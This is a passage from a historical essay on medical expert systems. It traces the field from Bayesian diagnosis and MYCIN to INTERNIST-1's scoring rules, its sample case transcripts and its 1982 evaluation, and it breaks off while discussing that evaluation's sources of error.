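# From INTERNIST-1 to QMR and after: medical expert systems as advisers to doctors instead of replacements

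## Computers and medical diagnosis before INTERNIST-1

A medical expert system is a computer program that reasons about patients using specialist knowledge written down by people. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built one of the best known, INTERNIST-1, in the 1970s. A physician entered the facts of a hard case in internal medicine, and the program was meant to deliver the diagnoses. In the 1980s some of the same researchers rebuilt it as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools that a physician consults while keeping control of the case. The change reflects a distinction as old as medical computing, between advisory systems, whose output goes to a clinician who decides what to do with it, and autonomous systems, whose output takes effect without a clinician's decision on the individual case.

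The Pittsburgh group had earlier work to build on. Engineers and doctors had been trying to use computers for diagnosis since the late 1950s, and by the mid-1970s they had two rival methods and a fairly clear idea of what made the problem hard.

### How a physician reaches a diagnosis

A patient comes in with a cough that has lasted three weeks. The physician starts collecting findings, which are any items of history, symptoms, physical signs or test results recorded about a patient. Well before the findings are complete, the physician thinks of a few diseases that could explain them. This list of diseases is called the differential diagnosis, and the physician uses it to decide what to check next. High fever would favour pneumonia over bronchitis, so the physician takes a temperature. A chest X-ray would separate the two better, so the physician may order one. The physician reorders the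 list after each result, until one disease stands out clearly enough to treat.

Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, point out that physicians often act before they have worked through all the information they have, because a full interpretation takes time and some possibilities are urgent. Treatment also informs diagnosis, since a patient's improvement on a drug is evidence about the disease.

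The greatest complication is that a patient can have several diseases at once. Pneumonia and bronchitis are alternative explanations for the same cough, but a patient with pneumonia may also have kidney disease, and a physician who assumes that only one diagnosis can be right will miss one of them. Diseases can also hide each other. Szolovits and Pauker describe two disorders, one that raises the level of an ion in the blood and one that lowers it. The measured level may be normal, which nobody would list as a sign of either disease. Such cases are common in modern hospitals because most patients with a known disease are already on treatment meant to counteract its effects.

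### Diagnosis as calculation

Robert Ledley, a dentist who had moved into computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, gave the field its first theory in 1959, in an article on how logic and probability could describe a physician's reasoning. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* ranks it above everything else published on the subject before 1960. Their second article that year, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), said that computers might bring quantitative methods to differential diagnosis and help a doctor compare courses of action, but that few people had reported studies and the methods still needed testing under practical conditions.

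The central tool was Bayes' rule, which turns the frequency of a finding in a disease into the probability of the disease given the finding:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

In an invented example, 90 of 100 patients with a persistent cough have bronchitis and 10 have pneumonia. High fever occurs in 60% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the bronchitis patients, so 6 people with pneumonia and 9 with bronchitis have it. The probability that a patient with a cough and high fever has pneumonia is therefore 6 out of 15, or 40%, up from 10% for a cough alone. Bronchitis is still more likely, even though high fever is six times as common in pneumonia, because nine times as many patients had bronchitis to begin with.

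If an X-ray shows a shadow in 90% of pneumonia cases and 5% of bronchitis cases, then on average 5.4 of the 6 feverish pneumonia patients and 0.45 of the 9 feverish bronchitis patients will have a shadow. The probability of pneumonia for a patient with both a fever and a shadow therefore rises to 92%.

That second step assumes that, among people with the same disease, those with fever are no more likely than the rest to have a shadow on the film. If the assumption fails, someone has to count how often each combination of findings occurs in each disease, and twenty yes-or-no findings make more than a million combinations. This was the standing objection to Bayesian programs. Szolovits and Pauker recall that fully describing how findings depend on one another seemed to require a vast number of estimates even for a small problem, while the assumption of independence was plainly wrong.

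Anthony Gorry, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built the most thorough program of this kind. His *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967) divided diagnosis into parts that later designers kept returning to. An inference function applies Bayes' rule to the findings so far. A test-selection function decides whether to stop or request another test. A pattern-sorting function decides which findings belong to the same problem. Given a cough and a sore ankle, for example, it may treat the ankle as a separate problem. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described the program for medical readers.

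Test selection is the least obvious of the three. For each pair of diseases, a user of Gorry's program had to enter the cost of diagnosing one when the patient has the other, and for each test a cost in the same units, covering money, staff time, discomfort and danger. The patient with cough and fever in the earlier example has a 40% chance of pneumonia. Suppose missing a pneumonia costs 100 units and treating bronchitis as pneumonia costs 10. Diagnosing bronchitis now has an expected cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40, and diagnosing pneumonia has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6. A doctor who had to decide at once should therefore treat for pneumonia, even though bronchitis is more likely. If the doctor takes an X-ray first and treats only the patients with a shadow, the expected cost of error falls from 6 to 4.3. The X-ray is worth the difference, 1.7 units, and the program requests it if it costs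 less than that. When no remaining test is worth its cost, the program stops and gives a diagnosis. Setting the costs is harder than the arithmetic, because somebody must put a missed pneumonia and a radiographer's time on the same scale.

Gorry wanted to exploit what computers do well rather than imitate human diagnosticians, and he meant his program to be used "in conjunction with a human diagnostician". He conceded that his outline made the doctor sound passive, running tests on request, but added that the doctor could also try out hypotheses and overrule the program's choice of test.

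### Hopes and disappointments

Others expected more, and sooner. *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019) describes a group of Cornell and Mount Sinai physicians and IBM engineers who set out in the late 1950s to calculate every diagnosis in haematology, first with punch cards and then on an IBM 704. In 1959 the group hoped that the machine would revise its own tables of disease from raw patient data, perhaps more accurately than physicians could. Keeve Brodman, a Cornell psychiatrist whose team tried its program on nearly 6,000 outpatients, believed by 1959 that every step in interpreting symptoms could be logical enough for a machine to do. The inventor Vladimir Zworykin was more cautious. He thought electronic memory would supplement the physician's own, and he complained of "the misconception that we were trying to replace the doctor".

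By 1969 the Cornell haematologists had conceded that they could promise only a program that agreed with the existing textbooks, even though haematology was a relatively easy field. Greene and Lea also record that experts often disagreed about the correct diagnosis, so developers had trouble saying when a program was right, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Octo Barnett, Gorry's co-author, spent the same years on a project to computerise Massachusetts General Hospital, where the systems broke down under the strain of patient care. In 1968 he lamented an "awesome gap" between the claims and the reality.

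William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, nevertheless forecast in *Medicine and the Computer* (1970) that computing would have its main effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". In a long passage quoted in *Computer Laboratory for Clinical Decision-Making* (Gorry, 1974), he argued that doctors were scarce, that few wanted to work in rural or poor urban districts, and that medical knowledge was growing faster than they could absorb it. Computers that scheduled admissions and kept records would ease the strain on doctors but solve neither problem, whereas a computer used as an intellectual tool might make the health-care system of 2000 basically different from that of 1970. Schwartz expected this change to cause social problems, including legal and psychological ones, and wanted people to consider them in advance.

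The forecast combines two quite different futures. Doctors would still make the diagnosis if a machine augmented their memory, but not if it largely replaced their intellectual functions. Seventeen years later, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) described the prediction as one of "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect", without mentioning replacement. They also admitted that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians.

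By 1974 Gorry was working with Schwartz. A research proposal from that year shows that their group no longer considered decision theory enough on its own for a program that could handle serious illness. According to Gorry, no existing program could cope with diseases that change over time or with several diseases in one patient. He blamed the lack of a good theory of how clinicians think, and proposed to develop one by studying experts at work.

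### Rules in place of statistics

Programs built on what experts know came to be called "expert systems" during the 1970s, when, as Shortliffe and Fagan wrote in 1982, several lines of artificial-intelligence research came together. Their builders separated the knowledge base, which records which findings go with which diseases and how strongly, from the reasoning procedure, the general method that applies this knowledge to a patient. A specialist could then correct or extend the medical knowledge without rewriting the program. Other diagnostic programs made the same separation. Rogers and Ryack's diagram of a typical diagnostic program puts disease probabilities in one box and decision rules in another, and Gorry's program could in principle have diagnosed faulty electronics if someone had supplied a different file. Expert systems differed in drawing their knowledge more from specialists'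 judgement than from counts of past cases.

MYCIN became the model for this approach. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote it at Stanford in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics, with doses adjusted to body weight. Its knowledge base held about 600 rules of the form "if these things are true, then conclude this". A simplified teaching version contains a typical rule: if the culture comes from blood, the organism is Gram-negative and rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. The program worked backwards from its goal. Choosing a treatment required identifying the organism, so it looked for rules with conclusions about organisms, then for rules or answers that would settle the conditions of those rules. When no rule could help, it asked the physician. If the physician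 asked why it had posed a question, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply.

The 0.4 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (false) to +1 (true) that an expert attaches to a rule. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second factor is multiplied by the difference between 1 and the first, then added to the first, so factors of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. The Stanford group chose this over Bayes' rule because they did not believe the assumption that findings are independent, and without it they would have had to ask experts for an unmanageable number of probabilities. Later analysis found that certainty factors also rest on doubtful assumptions. Unlike programs in most other fields of medicine, MYCIN did not have to work out whether two strongly suspected diseases were competing explanations or were both present. It could recommend treatment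 for both infections because, as Szolovits and Pauker explain, an untreated severe infection is usually more dangerous than the drug.

In 1979 Stanford researchers reported a test of MYCIN. For each of ten meningitis cases, they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the one the patient had actually received, and one each from seven physicians and a medical student. Eight infectious disease specialists then judged the prescriptions without knowing where each came from. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65% of their judgements, and those of five Stanford faculty members in 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two judgements out of eighty, so the result supports parity with specialists but not superiority. The judges also often disagreed with all the prescribers, including their own colleagues.

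MYCIN never entered clinical practice. Some observers worried about who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, but the larger obstacle was practical. The program ran on a big shared computer with no link to patient records, and a doctor had to type in the whole case by answering one question after another.

Rule-based programs were also difficult to enlarge. According to Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, an author had to foresee how each rule would interact with every other, and new rules often disrupted old ones in ways that were hard to fix. By 1987 nearly all the successes of rule-based systems were outside medicine, in jobs such as diagnosing faults on telephone lines, where the domain is small and mistakes are tolerable.

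### A scale of roles for the machine

"Computer diagnosis" can mean very different ways of dividing the work between doctor and machine. The table orders them by how much the machine does, using the patient with cough and fever as the example.

| Role of the program | What it returns | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up facts | How often pneumonia causes high fever | All the reasoning |
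| Criticise a clinician's idea | Findings that count against the doctor's diagnosis of bronchitis | Forms the idea, then keeps or drops it |
| Propose diagnoses | A list: bronchitis, pneumonia, tuberculosis and others | Chooses from the list or looks beyond it |
| Conclude a diagnosis | "Pneumonia" | Accepts or rejects the conclusion, and treats |
| Act on a diagnosis | An antibiotic order sent to the pharmacy | Nothing on this case |

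Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits observe that a program can examine a physician's plan far more easily than it can create one. They add that when a program proposes possible diagnoses, the list is usually long and serves mainly as a check that the doctor has overlooked nothing.

A medical program is advisory if a doctor decides whether to act on its conclusions, and autonomous if it acts on them itself. MYCIN named the organism, the drug and the dose, but it was still advisory because a physician would have had to decide whether to prescribe. A program can therefore be advisory however much of the reasoning it does. If a doctor approves every conclusion without reading it, the program is advisory only in form, because the doctor contributes nothing to the decision. The doctor's skill also matters, since a specialist is better able than a novice to notice an absurd answer. Szolovits and Pauker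 were already asking in 1979 how a program's intended audience should affect its design.

Gorry's program, MYCIN, and the program that Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds wrote for acute abdominal pain could all reach conclusions, but only within the narrow field each was built for. The Pittsburgh group noted in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant* that nobody had successfully adapted a program from a limited field to general use. Their own project took on all of internal medicine from the start.

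## How INTERNIST-1 reached a diagnosis, 1974–1982

The project began with Jack Myers, who chaired the department of medicine at Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970 and had a national reputation for solving puzzling cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalled two problems he had noticed as chairman. Internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to remember, and busy doctors often failed to think of a disease, especially a rare one, even when they knew every relevant fact about it. A computer could store the facts, and he wondered whether it could also help doctors think of the right disease.

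Myers knew no more about computers than the average layman. A colleague introduced him to Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the university's business school, who knew nothing about medicine. Randolph Miller, a second-year medical student who had programmed since high school, joined them in March 1973.

### A first attempt that reasoned from causes

Myers taught Pople diagnosis by talking him through dozens of clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), published hard cases that an expert discusses before learning the proven diagnosis. At each step, Myers had to explain what a finding meant and why it made him think of certain diseases. He came to feel he had undergone a sort of psychoanalysis, and people jokingly nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

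The first program followed these explanations closely. It held a network of causes in which a disease produces one disturbance in the body, that disturbance produces another, and the last produces something a doctor can observe. The program started from the observations and searched backwards for a disease that would account for them. Logicians call this abduction, and Pople worked out a general method for doing it by machine in *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic*.

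The search took far too long. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, explains why using the example of a patient with jaundice and pallor. Jaundice means too much bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the blood. One form of the excess comes from blocked bile flow or damaged liver cells, each of which has several causes. Pallor has its own chains of possible causes. To find that cirrhosis could explain both findings, the program had to follow the chains from each until two of them met. In Pople's simplified diagram the meeting points are up to five links away, and in a full network they could be a dozen or more. Nine separate routes lead from pallor to some form of cirrhosis. If every finding had nine routes, there would be 81 ways to combine the routes for two findings and 59,049 ways for five.

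Miller (2010) confirms in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. The program looked for a single explanation for all the findings, so it also failed to settle on an answer when a patient had two unrelated diseases or a finding that no disease explained. Myers thought his own teaching was partly to blame. He had explained a great deal of anatomy and physiology so that Pople could follow him, although diagnosticians consciously use such detail in only a minority of cases.

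At Myers's suggestion, the group turned to a more empirical design, which connected most findings directly to diseases and left out the steps between. Myers dates the new design to 1972, while Miller remembers the old one as still being phased out when he arrived in 1973. Pople first demonstrated the new program in 1974. The group called it DIALOG, for diagnostic logic, until they learned that another product already used the name. Pople, Myers and Miller (1975) reported in *DIALOG* that the database covered about half of the major diseases of internal medicine.

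### What the knowledge base contained

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that by 1982 the knowledge base held more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. It had taken 15 person-years to build, and the group estimated that it included 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

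Each profile lists the findings that occur in one disease. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, runs from age and sex through symptoms, physical signs and blood tests to what a pathologist sees in a sample of liver. Two numbers stand beside each finding:

- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, expresses how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should consider this disease as its explanation.
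- Frequency, from 1 to 5, expresses how often patients with the disease have the finding.

A finding's frequency and evoking strength can differ widely. If the figures from the earlier cough example held in general, high fever would have a frequency of 3 in the pneumonia profile (about half of cases, here 60%) but an evoking strength of only 2 (a substantial minority of instances, here 40%). In the bronchitis profile, it would have a frequency of 1 and an evoking strength of 3. Evoking strength therefore already reflects how common a disease is, which is a separate number in Bayes' rule.

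A third number, import, depends only on the finding, not on the disease. It runs from 1 to 5 and measures how important it is to explain the finding. A massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5, while loss of appetite has an import of 1 because it occurs in so many illnesses.

The knowledge base also contained about 2,600 links between diseases. A link records that one disease causes another, precedes it, predisposes to it, or tends to occur alongside it for unknown reasons. For example, a clot in a leg vein may cause a clot in the lung, and AIDS predisposes to a particular pneumonia. The group also gave profiles to some important conditions that are not strictly diseases, such as chronic heart failure, so that links could connect them to their causes.

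About 6,500 further entries described how findings relate to one another. They allowed the program to infer that a patient with infrequent periods is female. They also kept it from suggesting inadvisable tests, such as a needle biopsy of the liver in a patient with very few platelets, who might bleed.

### Where the numbers came from

Myers insisted that INTERNIST-1's disease profiles be based on published evidence, although he had a photographic memory and could have served as his own source. Builders of other expert systems usually interviewed a specialist and wrote down the answers. As Miller describes the procedure, a medical student, resident or faculty member chose a disease, read the textbooks, and then went through 50 to 250 journal articles, which took two to four weeks of full-time work. A finding entered the profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had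 examined themselves. The average profile had 85 findings. The contributor presented the profile at a seminar, where Myers and other clinicians compared it with those of similar diseases.

Myers first tested the profile on an artificial textbook case, then on published CPCs and difficult local patients. If the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, he did what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to find out whether a gap in the knowledge base was responsible. He changed a profile only when the literature supported the change, never just to make the program get a case right. This rule slowed progress, but without it, success on old cases would have been poor evidence of how the program would perform on new ones.

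The evidence behind the numbers was uneven. Frequencies came from counting patients in published reports. Evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians. Once half the disease profiles existed, though, contributors could check a new evoking strength against those of other diseases that cause the same finding. Miller calls the frequencies firmly based on the literature, but Pople, writing in 1982, considered even these largely subjective because published reports varied so much.

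### Scoring a disease

A consultation began with the physician typing in the patient's findings, both those present and those known to be absent. For each finding present, the program looked up every disease with that finding on its profile and added the disease to a master list of hypotheses. It then sorted the information about each hypothesis into four lists:

1. findings in the patient that the disease explains
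2. findings expected in the disease but absent from the patient
3. findings in the patient that the disease does not explain
4. findings on the disease's profile about which the program had no information

The last list supplied questions to ask. The first three produced the score, as the table shows.

| Value | Evoking strength: points for an explained finding | Frequency: points for an expected finding that is absent | Import: points for an unexplained finding |
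|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to suggest a diagnosis: +1 | (not used) | (not used) |
| 1 | Disease is a rare cause of the finding: +4 | Finding is rare in the disease: −1 | Usually unimportant: −2 |
| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances: +10 | Occurs in a substantial minority of cases: −4 | Can often be ignored: −6 |
| 3 | Disease is the most common cause: +20 | Occurs in about half of cases: −7 | Medium importance: −10 |
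| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause: +40 | Occurs in most cases: −15 | Can rarely be ignored: −20 |
| 5 | Finding occurs in this disease only: +80 | Occurs in essentially all cases: −30 | Must have an explanation: −40 |

The points roughly double from one step to the next. Pople explains that the group wanted two findings with an evoking strength of 4 to count as much as one with a strength of 5, and two 3s as much as one 4. The values have no other basis in theory, and some of their consequences are slightly odd. For example, a disease loses only 30 points when a finding expected in every case is missing, so a single finding unique to the disease, worth 80 points, outweighs two such absences.

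The printed profile of alcoholic hepatitis is detailed enough for a worked example. Suppose a patient is a chronic alcoholic with jaundice and a moderately enlarged liver. A blood test for SGOT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, gives a result between 120 and 400. The patient has no fever, and has one other finding, with an assumed import of 4, that alcoholic hepatitis does not explain.

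| Finding | Value used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Moderately enlarged liver | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| SGOT 120 to 400 | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| No fever | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Unexplained finding | Import 4 (assumed) | −20 |
| Total | | −7 |

Jaundice adds only 4 points because so many other conditions cause it. A biopsy now shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of damaged protein inside liver cells. This finding has an evoking strength of 3 for the disease, so it adds 20 points and raises the score from −7 to 13.

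The program's decision depends only on the gap between a disease's score and those of its rivals, so neither −7 nor 13 means anything alone. Suppose that one rival stood at −30 before the biopsy and that its profile doesn't include Mallory bodies, which also have an import of 4. The biopsy adds 20 points to alcoholic hepatitis and subtracts 20 from the rival, so the gap between them widens from 23 to 63.

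Myers warned that under this rule, if a contributor forgot to list a finding for a disease, the program treated it as one that never occurs in that disease, so the correct diagnosis lost points when a patient had it. Because the program added points for each finding, it also counted two findings that nearly always occur together twice. Simple Bayesian programs had the same problem because they assumed that findings were independent.

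### Separating rivals from companions

A ranked list of diseases is of limited use when a patient may have several. The top five entries could be competing diagnoses of one illness, five separate illnesses, or a mixture. Pople thought earlier programs had failed doctors on this point. They worked from a fixed list of candidates and assumed that the patient had exactly one of them. A doctor who knows which list to use has already solved much of the problem, and in a baffling case the doctor does not know.

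The group had first hoped to use a family tree of diseases and treat those in the same branch as competing diagnoses. Acute viral hepatitis, for example, falls under infections of the liver cells, which fall under diseases of the liver. But the tree allowed each disease only one place, and many belong in several. Infectious mononucleosis is an infection of both the liver and the lymph nodes. Alcoholic hepatitis may look like blocked bile flow in one patient and massive death of liver cells in another.

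The program therefore drew up its groups afresh for each patient, using a rule that Miller and colleagues call "remarkably powerful yet simple". Two diseases are competitors if everything that one leaves unexplained is also left unexplained by the other, or the reverse. Otherwise both may be present. If E(A) and E(B) are the sets of the patient's findings that diseases A and B explain, the rule is:

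A and B compete if E(A) ⊆ E(B) or E(B) ⊆ E(A)

In other words, two diseases compete when adding the second explains nothing that the better of the two does not explain already.

An invented patient has a cough, a fever, a shadow on the chest X-ray and protein in the urine. Pneumonia explains the first three findings and bronchitis only the first two. Since pneumonia explains everything that bronchitis does, the program treats the two as competitors, so that, as Myers put it, "apples are compared with apples and not oranges". A kidney disease that explains the protein and the fever does not compete with pneumonia, because each explains something the other does not, and the program allows that the patient may have both.

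The program applied the rule to the disease at the top of the list. It first temporarily set aside all diseases that had scored far below that one. Without this step, a disease that explained only the fever would have counted as a competitor of pneumonia. The top disease and its remaining competitors formed what the group called a problem area, and the program treated the patient as having exactly one of them. It had now built its own differential diagnosis and could proceed by elimination.

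Diseases that affect the whole body had an unfair advantage over diseases of a single organ, because their long profiles could explain some findings of almost every kind. The group therefore split whole-body diseases into parts. Lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, got one profile for its effects on the kidneys, which the program could compare with other kidney diseases, and another for its effects on the brain. A special link connected the parts.

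### Choosing questions and reaching a conclusion

The program announced, or "concluded", a diagnosis when the disease had no competitors left in its problem area or led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points. The group chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. In the example above, alcoholic hepatitis led its competitor by 63 points after the biopsy, so the program would have kept asking questions.

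It chose them by one of three strategies, depending on how close the competition was.

| State of the competition | Strategy | What the program asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more diseases within 45 points of the leader | Ruling out | Findings that the candidates usually cause, in the hope that a "no" would eliminate some |
| Two to four diseases within 45 points | Discriminating | Findings that would drive the scores of the leading candidates apart |
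| Nearest competitor 46 to 89 points behind | Pursuing | Findings that point strongly to the leader |

With a gap of 63 points, the program would pursue alcoholic hepatitis. The strongest pointer left on the profile is a particular pattern of white blood cells in the liver sample, which has an evoking strength of 3. If the pathologist had seen this pattern and the rival again lost 20 points for not explaining it, the scores would be 33 and −70. The gap would then be 103, and the program would conclude alcoholic hepatitis.

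INTERNIST-1 asked questions in small batches because recalculating after each answer took too much computing time. It asked first about the patient's history, then about the physical examination, and last about laboratory tests, which it graded by cost and danger. A liver biopsy may be the most informative test for a patient with jaundice, but the program didn't ask for one until it had run out of useful cheaper, safer questions. After each batch it recalculated every score and redefined the problem area, so it could drop an unpromising line of inquiry and start another.

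When the program concluded a disease, it removed all the findings that disease explained. It then started again with the remaining findings and gave a bonus to every disease linked to the one just concluded. The bonus was 20 points times the frequency on the link. Alcoholic hepatitis had a link of frequency 2 to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, so concluding the hepatitis would give the encephalopathy 40 points, as much as one finding with an evoking strength of 4. The cycle continued until no remaining finding had an import above 2. Myers recalled that the program once made eleven correct diagnoses in a single patient.

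Sometimes the program ran out of useful questions before any disease had a sufficient lead. If it was pursuing one disease at the time, it concluded that the patient had that disease anyway. If several diseases were still close together, it deferred the problem and moved on to other findings. It might return to the problem later, when a bonus could help settle it. If the problem stayed unresolved, the program listed the diseases in ranked order and noted that it had not decided between them. Once it had reached a conclusion, later evidence could not reverse it.

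INTERNIST-1 judged a diagnosis by its lead over rivals instead of its absolute score, a choice that has some experimental support. Pople cites a 1981 MIT thesis in which H. Sherman gave the same knowledge of birth defects to two programs. One copied INTERNIST-1's method, and the other accepted any diagnosis whose score passed a fixed threshold, as an earlier program from MIT and Tufts had done. In 35 cases, the INTERNIST-1 method found the correct syndrome 34 times and reached no conclusion once. The threshold method found it 30 times, reached no conclusion in four cases, and produced a wrong syndrome in two, in one of them alongside the right one. The difference was not statistically significant. Both wrong syndromes had a close rival, which would have kept the INTERNIST-1 method from reaching a conclusion. In three cases, the correct syndrome was well ahead of its rivals but fell short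 of the threshold because stray or missing findings had lowered its score.

### A liver case from 1969

On 15 May 1981 the group ran INTERNIST-1 on a case that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, and Miller and colleagues printed the transcript with comments. The patient was a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver, fluid in her abdomen, a flapping tremor of the hands, arthritis and sharp chest pain. The user typed in 50 findings that she had and 15 that she did not. Each entry had to match the program's vocabulary exactly, as in "ABDOMEN FLUID WAVE" or "SGOT 120 TO 400". The program could not represent time, so the list did not show the order of events in her history.

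The user chose which findings to enter, then typed "GO" to turn the case over to the program. It ranked chronic active hepatitis, a persistent inflammation of the liver, first and printed 24 findings that this disease explained. It listed another 15 under "DISREGARDING", including the chest pain, tremor and high blood ammonia. One competitor remained, primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the small bile ducts, so the program began to discriminate between the two. Alcoholic hepatitis did not appear. The user had reported that the woman was not an alcoholic and had no fever, and each of those absences took 15 points off that disease's score.

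The program then asked about fats in the blood, because high cholesterol would favour the cirrhosis and low cholesterol the hepatitis. The published case did not mention cholesterol, so the user answered that the result was not available. The user answered no to the next two questions, about fatty deposits in the skin and an unusual form of red blood cell. Two questions about urea in the blood followed, which had nothing to do with either disease. They checked for kidney failure, because it would make the next test, of urine, unreliable. The urine result was not available either. The program concluded chronic active hepatitis after six specific questions and no positive answers. According to the comments, it had probably been close to that conclusion before it asked anything.

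The program next turned to the fluid in the abdomen and, without asking another question, concluded transudative ascites, fluid that seeps out of the blood vessels. A link from the hepatitis had given this diagnosis a bonus. Another link favoured hepatic encephalopathy, which explained the tremor and the ammonia that the program had earlier disregarded. The program asked whether anyone had taken a sample of spinal fluid. Nobody had, and no other useful question remained, so it concluded encephalopathy even though the diagnosis had not reached the normal threshold. The user then stopped the run because the program had covered all the relevant major diagnoses. Otherwise it would have looked for causes of the arthritis and the chest pain.

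The program chose which problem to work on, which findings to set aside, which diseases to compare, which questions to ask and in what order, and when to conclude. It automatically relaxed its standard of proof for the third diagnosis. The user supplied facts, answered questions with yes, no or not available, and decided when to switch the program off.

The user had a little more freedom than that list suggests. When the program requested general findings, such as "TEMPERATURE", the user could enter any other finding instead. Pople (1982) points this out in the notes to a second case in *Internist-I transcript*, and adds that typing "GO" "passes the initiative back to the program". The patient in that case was a man with fever, aching muscles, jaundice and failing kidneys who had been near rabbits or other small mammals. He had leptospirosis, an infection that people catch from animals, and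 the hospital's doctors had diagnosed it correctly.

The program began with five liver diseases and disregarded the patient's exposure to animals. Leptospirosis reached the top of the list, alongside one competing diagnosis, only after the user had answered "no" to several questions about abdominal pain. The answer about shaking chills then separated the two, and a positive antibody test confirmed leptospirosis. The program then attributed the liver trouble to the same infection, but it asked twenty or more questions about the kidneys without reaching a conclusion, and the user interrupted it.

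Pople thought it highly probable that most experienced physicians would have put the same facts together and considered leptospirosis from the outset. A physician at the terminal who did so could have helped the program by entering the antibody result early, but could not have entered the suspicion itself, because the vocabulary for describing a case consisted of findings. Pople reported that physicians who had used the program on real patients wanted to know where its questions came from and whether it had considered reasonable alternatives, "most notably" their own. He proposed that the program's successor let physicians enter their own interpretation of a case and ask for a criticism of it.

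## From INTERNIST-1 to QMR, 1982–1990

In August 1982 Miller and colleagues published the first systematic test of INTERNIST-1 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program did about as well as the doctors who had treated the patients, but the group concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. In response, Pople set out to improve the program's reasoning, while Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base as it was and changed the program's purpose.

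### A test on 19 published cases

The group intended the evaluation only to find the program's strengths and weaknesses and to get a rough estimate of its skill. They stated that CPCs should not be used to validate a program for patient care. Their cases came from the journal's own series, the *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*. They had already used many cases from this series to find gaps in the knowledge base, so they chose cases from 1969, a year from which they had run none. They left the knowledge base unchanged throughout the trial and gave the program only the findings that the expert discussant had received.

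Project members first read the final diagnoses of 42 cases and rejected every case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, because the program could not diagnose a disease it had no profile for. Nineteen cases remained, about as many as they expected. If the knowledge base covered 75% of major diagnoses and a typical case had three, the chance of covering all three was 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

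This selection was reasonable for a test of the reasoning, but it made the program look better than it would in practice, where nobody removes such patients in advance. Miller and colleagues reported that the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the rest. On the full set of cases, the program's success rate would therefore have been lower by a quarter or more. Project members had also seen the diagnoses before anyone entered a case. Entering a case takes judgement about which findings to include and which of some 3,550 terms to describe them with, and knowing the diagnosis could have influenced that judgement.

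The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them, which pathologists had confirmed or everyone agreed on. The group compared the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts who had discussed the cases. A correct diagnosis could be definitive, stating outright that the patient had the disease, or tentative, putting the disease at the top of an unresolved list, so a list with the right disease in second place counted as wrong.

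| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Total proven diagnoses | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Wrong disease named, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong disease named, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the clinicians 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). A difference of three diagnoses is too small to show that the clinicians were better than the program. The discussants found ten more than the program, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

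INTERNIST-1 also made fewer definitive diagnoses than the doctors, with 22 against 31 for the clinicians and 40 for the discussants. About three-quarters of the definitive diagnoses were correct in each case (77%, 74% and 73%). The discussants did better mainly because they made more definitive diagnoses.

INTERNIST-1 made seven correct diagnoses that the clinicians or the discussant had missed, and it missed seven others that both had made. No doctor used the program's output during the trial, so the trial could not show whether seeing its conclusions would have helped doctors or misled them.

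### What went wrong

Miller and colleagues thought the program had done remarkably well for such simple methods. They spent much of the article on the program's errors, some of which came from the knowledge base and some from the reasoning procedure.

The most frequent failure, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program concluded that a patient had a disease, it attributed every finding on the disease's profile to that disease, but the profiles mixed the effects of a disease with the conditions that bring it on. In one case, the program concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium helps to cause encephalopathy rather than resulting from it, so the program should have looked for whatever had lowered the potassium.

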